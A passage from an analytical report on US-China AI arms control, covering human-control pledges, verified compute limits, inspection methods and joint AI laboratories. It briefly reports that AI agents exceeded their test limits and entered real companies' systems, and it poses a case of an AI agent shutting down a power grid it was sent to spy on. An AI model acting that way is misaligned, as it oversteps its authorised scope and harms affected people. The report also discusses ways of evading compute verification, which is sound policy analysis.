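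These measures would cost little, but they would reduce secrecy and the president's freedom to act, and a sudden rush to regulate AI-derived weapons might convince China that such weapons were close. Stronger guarantees would require much greater sacrifices. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that disable American data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. An enemy might fool those sensors, and an American government that was already attacking China could attack the chips' host as well. Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today.

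Patell and Guest's argument is strongest as a warning about American policy. McGuire wants to convince Beijing that it will never catch up. If that worked without a believable limit on how the United States would use its lead, Beijing would have the fear that Patell and Guest want to prevent. But restraint in using AI doesn't protect anyone from a system that its developers can't control. Their proposal also covers only one country so far, because they leave open how China could make similar commitments, or whether the two countries could make stronger ones together.

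### The statements of 2024 and 2026

The two governments have so far preferred declarations, which require no deposits or new laws. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander). Both governments included the sentence in their published summaries of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

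The sentence covers the decision to fire but not the information a leader bases it on. An AI system could analyze radar data, report that missiles were coming and recommend a response, leaving the president a few minutes to approve it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. An officer used to trusting a usually accurate AI might not have overruled it.

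The understanding of November 2026 covers more weapons but has much weaker support. Bessent described it three ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne. He said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a decision to fire at a single drone, while the last would require a person only at the start of a large operation.

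Xinhua confirmed none of these versions and reported only Xi's general remark about human control. Xi had also made that remark at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे* (2026), so it is not evidence of a new military pledge.

Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI, though it would have been a natural place for a sentence on human control. The omission proves little, because Russia also had to agree to the text. The declaration itself is restraint in words only. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, noted that it gave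 no date for the talks and contained no arms control commitments. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told them, "We need much more than rhetoric."

### Four hard cases

Bessent's three versions give different answers in cases that military planners already face.

| Case | A human in any military decision | No autonomy in major military actions | A human involved in launching any major operation |
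|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves an AI's choice of target in seconds | Permits it | Probably permits it | Permits it |
| A ship's missile defences fire by themselves | Forbids it, unless switching them on counts | Permits it, if one interception is not "major" | Permits it |
| A commander launches a drone swarm that picks its own targets | Forbids it, unless the launch counts | Forbids it if the attack is "major" | Permits it |
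| An AI agent sent to spy on a power grid shuts it down | Forbids it if the grid attack counts as military | Forbids it if the attack counts as military and "major" | Unclear, because nobody meant to launch an attack |

The most serious weakness in the wording is that an officer who approves a target in seconds satisfies every version of it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had suggested in Gaza. Israel's military disputed the account and said its analysts checked targets independently. At that rate, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift, and would be involved in each decision but probably have little control over it.

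Missile defence is the best argument against a strict rule. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so since the 1980s navies have used defences that can fire automatically. Forbidding them would get sailors killed without making anyone else much safer. But automatic defences sometimes misidentify targets. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The operators could have intervened, but they had little time and had learned to trust the machine.

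Drone swarms are harder to restrict, because autonomy is most valuable when the enemy jams the radio link between the drones and their operators. A rule that requires a person to approve each strike would fail in the battle over Taiwan that both countries are preparing for. Either side could also describe an attack made up of 500 small strikes as 500 minor actions. A workable rule could require a commander to set the area, the kinds of target and a time limit, after which the drones must stop.

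In the cyber case, the person who approved the operation never chose the result. AI agents have already gone beyond the limits of their tests and entered real companies' systems. Spy agencies and contractors also carry out cyber operations, and a government could say that a pledge on military decisions doesn't apply to them. To be useful, the pledge would have to cover effects, such as damage to a power grid, no matter who caused them.

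Existing policies suggest that both governments would choose a loose reading. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean a person must approve every shot. At UN talks in 2018, China defined the weapons it wanted to ban as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. A swarm with an off switch would fall outside that definition. A stronger pledge would require a commander who has the time, information and authority to refuse, and each government would publish its rules for ensuring this.

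### Promises that a government would keep anyway

If both armies can carry on as before, the 2026 pledge may have required no sacrifice from either side. MacCarthy and Schonander take a similar view of the 2024 statement but approve of it, because they think each government would have kept humans in control without the other's agreement. Such a promise is easy to keep, but a worried rival learns little from it.

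A promise that is easy to make can still change what a rival believes if an insincere government would be less likely to make it than a sincere one. Suppose each country will keep its weapons under human control only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and China puts the chance that the United States will do so at 40 per cent. A sincere American government would always sign a joint statement, while an insincere one would sign 60 per cent of the time, because officials who knew the truth might object or leak it. If the United States signs, China's estimate rises to 53 per cent, just above the threshold. If an insincere government would also always sign, the estimate stays at 40 per cent.

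The mathematician Robert Aumann raised a problem with this in 1990. In many stag hunts, a player who plans to hunt the hare still wants the other player to hunt the stag. The same is true of the AI race in the earlier example, where a country that races gets 5 if its rival holds back but only 2 if its rival races too. A country would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, so its rival would be unwise to rely on the promise alone.

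An easy promise may be useful mostly in domestic politics. An American general who opposes automating nuclear launch can point to the president's signature, and a future president who wants to automate it would have to explain the change. The promise also gives allies and rivals agreed wording to quote when they complain. These effects are modest, but they address Patell and Guest's worry that a government's intentions will change.

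Costly signals could add to them. Both armies could install controls that let a person halt a swarm, accept that these would slow their weapons, and show the controls to the other side at a joint demonstration. Congress could write the pledge into law. A government that planned to cheat might still do some of this. But it would gain only a slightly faster swarm, rather than the world domination at stake in Patell and Guest's example, so ordinary costs would be more convincing here. A demonstration would show that the controls exist, but not that soldiers would leave them on in a war.

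### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

Obama and Xi made the most relevant promise of this kind on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not provide for inspectors. Unlike a pledge to keep humans in control, it required one side to stop something it was doing on a large scale.

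Xi had strong reasons to agree. In May 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from theft. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to settle the matter before he arrived. No inspectors would check whether China kept the promise, but the threat of sanctions gave it a reason to do so.

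Chinese hacking fell sharply around this time. In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported that 72 groups it suspected of working from China had gone from breaking into about 60 networks a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. Another security company, CrowdStrike, detected an attempt to hack an American technology company the day after the two leaders made their promise.

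Several things other than the agreement could explain the fall. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private clients. The 2014 charges had embarrassed Beijing and shown that Americans could identify individual hackers. Much of the work also seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding, so attacks may have fallen less than they appeared to. The timing suggests the agreement did not start the decline, though it may have deepened or prolonged it. American officials generally thought the agreement had helped for a time.

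It did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the United States charged two men with working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. American and British officials accused China of breaking its promise, which China denied. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less reason to protect the relationship or to fear that sanctions would damage it.

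The wording had also left gaps and room for argument. It banned theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security, so it didn't cover the theft of about 22 million people's personal records from the US government's personnel office, which Americans had discovered that year and blamed on China. A stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, and an outsider can't easily tell which use the thief intended. The phrase "major military action" would leave similar room for argument.

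The record gives limited grounds for hope. The 2015 agreement had no inspectors, but it may have held for two or three years while breaking it seemed likely to bring a serious penalty. It failed once the threat of that penalty no longer deterred violations. A pledge on military AI would be harder to check. Under the 2015 agreement, American companies could look for Chinese hackers in their own networks, and security firms could publish what they found. Neither government can see whether an officer on the other side studied a target for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds.

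## Verified limits on AI development

A limit on AI development would be easier to check than a pledge about how officers choose targets, because each government could count the chips in the other's data centres. Inspectors there could check for breakout, a secret advance in breach of the limit, so neither side would have to take the other's word.

### Three proposals

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers knew how to control it, which might take decades.

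The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train better ones. Groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be kept in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

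The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A developer could cheat faster by linking many small clusters. If linking them wasted no computing power, 100 clusters could reach the upper threshold in a week.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government would sign such an agreement today, so they propose a staged path that starts with confidence-building and openness and adds restrictions as political support grows. The AI Dialogue and the incident channel would fit the first stage.

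In *The Closing Window*, published in August by the same institute, Barnett (2026) uses this system as a model and examines what could make it unworkable before governments want it. Barnett lists 15 such developments, including chip smuggling and a war between the two countries. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring equipment now, which would keep a limit possible without slowing AI.

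The third proposal is Plan A, set out in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release on 9 July. In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. After a temporary halt to training, their companies build stronger AI under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same pace. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, the governments freeze the ceiling and use these systems to work on safety. They lift the freeze in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives a plan of this kind a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He also puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent.

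| | Scher and colleagues | Barnett | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ operations | A threshold for governments to set | A shared ceiling that rises until 2035 |
| Chips | No more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings | All clusters above a certain size in monitored buildings | Nearly all chips in sites that both countries audit |
| Research | A ban on work that makes general AI more capable | A similar ban, with the exact scope left open | Companies publish their methods but not their models |
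| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Credible penalties, with force in extreme cases | Destruction of the newest data centres if the deal collapses |
| Duration | Until AI is safe to develop, perhaps decades | As long as governments see a need | A five-year pause, or longer if AI is still unsafe |

Plan A and the draft treaty differ mainly on how long a deal could last. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before lapsing, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted a much shorter time. On this view, a halt only postpones the race if nothing is solved before it ends.

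Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so it is safer to stop early. Barnett explains that stopping late is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a handful. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy.

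That argument for stopping early has become harder to apply. Barnett would leave existing models alone because they are not catastrophically dangerous, but counts any model that can substantially automate AI research as dangerous. Rendall and colleagues noted that AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new systems. If current models meet Barnett's definition of dangerous, or soon will, inspectors would have to check how people use AI as well as how developers train it.

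### Checking a limit, step by step

Each government would first declare its compute by listing its data centres, the chips in them and their uses. This needs no new technology. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged similar lists of missiles, and AI companies already keep the necessary records. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, describes the domestic rules that would support such a list. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Any unlisted data centre would be evidence of cheating, though the list alone wouldn't prove that a country is honest.

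Inspectors would then count chips, comparing the declaration with factory and sales records. New chips are easy to count because few factories make them, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Smuggled chips are harder to find. *Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

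Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent could matter a great deal. A country with the equivalent of a million H100s would have 15,000 unaccounted for, enough to reach the draft treaty's upper threshold in under a day. Plan A can tolerate this gap better because its ceiling is much higher and, by its estimate, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

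New chips could also report their location by answering signed messages from servers at known places. The delay in the answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position, and owners of older chips could refuse to install the necessary software.

The third step is to audit the data centres. Inspectors can count racks, seal doors, install cameras and measure electricity use with existing methods. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site continuously at first. Military data centres are the main obstacle, since either government may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors. Satellite images and power records can reveal a large building but not what its computers are doing. If the two sides trusted no other method, they could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would lose everything those chips would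 have produced.

The fourth step, checking workloads, mostly means distinguishing training from ordinary use. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore hinder training by limiting the speed of connections between racks. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than a day. But developers are learning to train with less communication, and nobody knows how well this would work for frontier models.

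A second method checks samples of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, proposes devices called network taps that record the data moving through a data centre. The operator keeps the recording and gives the inspectors only a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later change. The inspectors pick jobs at random, and a sealed computer inside the building runs them again to check whether the results match. If one job in 100 is illicit, 500 random checks have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls to about 5 per cent if only one in 10,000 is illicit.

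Most of these workload checks are still at the research stage. Engineers have the basic parts, such as taps and fingerprints, but no complete system that has withstood attacks by a state. One idea is to wipe each rack's memory regularly so that it cannot build up a secret model. An early test of this took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

The last step is to protect secrets during these checks. The sealed computer's only outside connection could be a very slow one that reports whether a job passed. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years. But a page of text describing a new training method would take about half a minute, so a slow connection protects models much better than ideas. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could solve this problem by showing mathematically that a computation followed the rules without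 revealing its contents. Such proofs now take vastly more computing than the original job, so operators could produce them only for a tiny sample of the work.

Neither country would trust a checking device the other built. Nuclear experts have spent three decades trying, with little success, to design electronics that both sides could trust. The draft design avoids this problem by letting each country use its own simple devices and compare the results.

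Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of compute among the things governments can check now or soon. Cost would be a minor obstacle if Kokotajlo is right to expect that the first equipment will cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

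### How long a pause could last

Detecting a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for a leading country and a follower six months behind. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. The response window, the time the leader has to act after a secret advance begins, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart its own programme.

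Gan assumes that at the start of a pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower advances partly by copying, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. For example, if the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 13 points a month by copying and 3.4 by its own research, it is about six months behind at that speed. Once it has closed half the gap, copying adds only 6.5 points a month, so closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

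The response window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that they stop improving AI but keep building data centres, doubling their compute every six months, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. After 24 months, a country that decided to cheat would have 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. The gap would still be 100 points, but the follower would close it in 5.74 months instead of 12.

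Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country caught cheating in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught within the window reaches 32 per cent, because its average payoff is then 2.5, the same as for complying. A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive, because inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat.

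| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so neither country would pay for the monitoring at month 24. The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, cooperation no longer holds. Changes to the terms or assumptions move the date:

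- If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research and verifies it, cooperation is worth more and holds to month 25.5.
- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds to month 31.8. By then, Gan's planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up.
- If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never holds.
- If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation holds only to month 10.9.
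- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months at the start, and cooperation never holds at the original monitoring cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took the lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these dates are not forecasts. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by holding back if it expects the other to race. The model shows that cooperation is possible under certain conditions, but not that governments would choose it.

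A government might also want more protection than the agreement in the model provides. A country that cheated despite the 32 per cent chance of being caught would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Lowering that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperation. Leaders who doubted that their rival would weigh the odds so calmly would find this agreement too weak.

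In another respect Gan may be too pessimistic, because the secret programme in the model runs at the follower's full strength. By Gan's rule, a project with only 1.5 per cent of the country's chips would do its own research at about an eighth of the speed. The short windows therefore apply better to a country that has found a way to misuse its declared data centres than to one that relies on hidden chips.

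Plan A's pause would last 60 months, well beyond any of these dates. The growth of compute shrinks the window, so the simplest way to keep it open would be to limit new data centres. Plan A instead calls for many more, to run the AI systems that work on safety. If the deal collapsed, this could start a faster race than the one the deal had stopped. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan's answer to this danger, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, within reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other seize them. This would not address an undetected breach, and it would require a government to destroy its most valuable machines during a crisis.

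### When inspection threatens security

Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but leaves out the damage that inspectors could do by learning too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), consider this the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but the same openness can show a rival how to defeat the side being inspected. When any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would reveal too much, the two sides arm even though both would prefer a limit.

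Iraq in the 1990s is one of their cases. UN inspectors were looking for banned weapons, most of which Iraq had already destroyed. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. The United States and Britain had bombed those forces, among other targets, in December 1998. Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors even where he had no weapons to hide.

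A list of AI data centres could likewise serve as a list of targets, especially if the two countries planned to deter each other by sabotage. Inspectors might also learn that their own country was further ahead than it had thought, which could tempt it to break out of the agreement. In Gan's model, if each government considered this exposure as costly as the inspections themselves, the total cost would double and cooperation could never begin. Protecting secrets is therefore as important to an agreement as detecting cheating.

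Barnett replies that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But missiles were easier to inspect, because an inspector could count them without learning how to build a better one, whereas the contents of an AI data centre are mostly ideas and data.

Governments avoided this problem in the Biological Weapons Convention by leaving out inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty for years. Soon after signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons while posing as a civilian drug maker. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its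 senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, is a troubling precedent for AI limits because the same equipment could make vaccines or weapons, just as the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. It also casts doubt on the plan to enforce a research ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But Biopreparat and its partners also employed tens of thousands, and for years almost nobody outside knew what they were doing. A defector who comes forward after 14 years is too late to help if other countries have only 12 months to respond.

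Training a frontier AI model is harder to hide than making biological weapons, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, while a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary factory. Inspectors at Soviet drug plants would have had nothing comparable to count. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said that the draft would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, and the United States could raise both objections to an AI treaty.

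### Better algorithms on fewer chips

Counting chips will lose its advantage if developers learn to train dangerous models with very few. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in AI. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

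That is still up to 100 times the draft treaty's upper threshold, but the difference may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁴ after just over four years at the slow rate, or less than 14 months at the fast rate. After 27 months at the fast rate, they would need only 10²² operations, which 16 unmonitored H100s can do in a week.

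Scher and colleagues respond with their research ban and the power to lower the thresholds. Lower thresholds would extend monitoring to smaller computers and eventually to ordinary ones. They call monitoring ordinary computers undesirable and perhaps impossible, so the draft treaty depends on the research ban, which is its hardest clause to verify.

A limit on chips would probably slow progress in algorithms as well, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The estimates of fast progress come from years in which companies could run as many experiments as they could afford. Under a limit, researchers could continue to make progress with small experiments or by thinking.

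Plan A relies less on a fixed ceiling on operations, because its inspectors could see each company's methods and adjust it. But if companies publish their methods, a secret project can use them too. The plan would therefore gain capability mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy, and is meant to finish before small computers become dangerous. This would be harder if, as Kaplan's evidence suggests, better algorithms raise capability faster than more chips, because companies would want to pursue them.

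A permanent limit on compute is implausible because training costs are falling, but a limit of a few years could still work if it started while frontier training needed thousands of chips. The two governments would need to review the thresholds at least yearly and keep testing what small models can do.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

The most obvious objection in Washington is that a limit would give up the American lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that theirs would. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended almost the opposite in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which called for a Manhattan Project for general intelligence. The usual reply to the objection is that a short lead is worth little if nobody can control the resulting AI, but this will convince only officials who already take that danger seriously.

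*Plan A* expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose much of their future power. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Others fear a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments have regulated food in much the same way for decades. The comparison works for factories and data centres, but a government that interviews scientists to find out what they are thinking about goes well beyond food inspection.

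Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, since he thinks Chinese developers copy enough from American ones to slow down with them. Gan's model gives this some support. In the model, a leader that stopped for 12 months to work on safety would cut the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. But a milder American rule, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, could raise the risk of catastrophe to 97 per cent, because it would slow the leader most when AI was most powerful and let a less careful follower catch up. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without it, even the 12-month stop leaves a risk of 94 per cent.

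Salib warned that Beijing would object to a freeze that kept China permanently in second place. Alexander argues that China should like Plan A because China is losing the race and would do better from an enforced tie. This argument holds only if the agreement lets China catch up. A limit on training alone would leave the United States with far more chips to run the AI systems both countries were allowed to build.

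If Chinese policymakers mainly want AI for their economy, as Chan (2026) told a House committee in April, a ban on superintelligence would interfere little with that goal. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would interfere much more, because it would stop China from training new general-purpose models for its factories and offices. The restrictions on publishing research and models would also reduce the openness that has attracted foreign users to Chinese models.

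Inspections would be difficult for China too. It has refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and it could make the same argument about its stock of chips. But China has for many years admitted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including to commercial factories. It may therefore object less to inspection itself than to inspection by Americans under a limit that favours them.

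In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends the more modest step of using the AI Dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Each country could, for example, offer one commercial data centre for a joint trial, with old chips and a published model, and let the other's engineers try to cheat the checks. Both would learn which checks work without having to limit any AI.

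## Joint projects, shared benefits and common institutions

American and Chinese engineers in a joint trial of inspection methods would work together for a while and then go back to building AI for their own countries. More ambitious proposals would make the cooperation permanent. The two countries could develop a frontier model in a single project (joint building), develop AI separately but divide some of the earnings (benefit-sharing), or follow rules set by an international body (common governance). A country could accept one of these ideas and refuse the others, though advocates often don't distinguish between them.

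### Building one model together

If the two governments jointly owned the only frontier model, neither would have a competitor, so they could spend as long as they needed on safety. Their best researchers could also study the same model instead of relying on each other's summaries.

Many proposals for a joint laboratory are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could afford alone. The label "CERN for AI" now covers very different plans. Most European versions would create a public laboratory with enough computing power to make Europe less dependent on American companies. The most drastic version is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members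 would stop everyone else from trying.

If OpenAI and Moonshot kept operating, a joint US-China laboratory would only add another competitor to the race. Giving the laboratory a monopoly could end the race, but the two governments would first have to enforce a ban on all other developers, which would require the same inspections as a verified limit on AI development.

The United States and China would also have to decide who owned a jointly developed model. CERN is a poor precedent for this. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Published particle physics research can do little harm, but anyone who downloaded a frontier model's weights could use them for cyberattacks. The two governments would probably need to own the model equally, through an organisation founded by treaty, and keep the weights secret.

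The project could encrypt the model's weights and give each government half of the key, so that neither could unlock them alone. But a computer has to hold the unlocked weights in its memory whenever the model answers a question, and whoever controls the building might copy them. The project would therefore need a site in a third country, guards from both sides, and sealed hardware that both sides trusted. Engineers don't yet know how to build such hardware.

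The hardest decision to share would be whether to release a model. If each government had a veto, either could stop the release of a dangerous model, but either could also block a safe one to extract a concession on chips or Taiwan. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* suggests a way round this. Early international organisations required unanimity because governments thought majority decisions violated their sovereignty. Technical unions gave up the rule in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, partly because their powers were narrow and partly because experts accepted majority votes more readily than diplomats did. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree on safety tests in advance and let a panel of scientists, some from neutral countries, decide by majority whether a model had passed.

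The United States and China already share one very large project, the ITER fusion reactor in southern France. The European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10 per cent, according to *lit review of some international organisations*, but many decisions must be unanimous. Members mostly contribute parts made in their own factories, and all have access to the results. Americans, Chinese and Russians have worked together under this arrangement since 2006, but progress has been slow. ITER's managers once hoped to start the reactor in 2016 and now plan to begin research in 2034. If companies carried on without a joint AI laboratory, one that ran even two years late would have little worth sharing.

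Researchers who leave a joint AI laboratory take its methods with them, whereas a country that leaves ITER, the international fusion project, can't take the reactor. Each government would therefore suspect the other of using all the joint project's findings in a secret national one. This is the most serious obstacle, because the joint project could then speed up the race it was meant to replace. Other countries would also have reason to fear a system that only Washington and Beijing controlled, and some might start their own projects.

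The two governments could begin with a system that neither would mind the other having, such as a model that flags dangerous DNA orders. They would need a modest cluster of chips in a country like Singapore, a contract on ownership and a rule for releasing the system. The project would do almost nothing to slow a race, but it would show whether the two sides could run an AI laboratory together.

### A project for allies only

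In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield analyses a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together. The partnership would exclude China, avoiding the problem of sharing secrets with it. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot worked and eventually absorb the members' remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that such a partnership could be safer, more secure and less adversarial than projects run by large companies or by one country.

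Joint development by the United States and its allies may ease the race among American companies. Once they had merged their work, they could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor. But China would face the combined money and talent of North America, Europe and East Asia, with no share in the results. A Chinese official might well find this more threatening than the present rivalry between companies. Allied development is therefore a plan for keeping a lead, and its value for safety depends on what the allies would offer China once they had that lead.

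The plan also assumes that companies would need governments' money. In 2024, Belfield expected that a single frontier training run in 2030 might use five gigawatts of electricity, and that its data centre would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case. Kaplan's evidence that better algorithms now contribute more than extra compute suggests this has started to happen.

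### Sharing what AI earns

Benefit-sharing leaves each country in charge of its own AI but makes losing less painful. Suppose that the winner of a race will gain 100 and the loser nothing. If both countries develop AI carefully, or if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Racing costs a country 10, mostly in added danger. The countries then agree that the winner will pay the loser a fixed amount, which changes A's average payoffs as follows:

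| Winner pays loser | B holds back: A holds back | B holds back: A races | B races: A holds back | B races: A races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 58 | 32 | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 46 | 44 | 40 |

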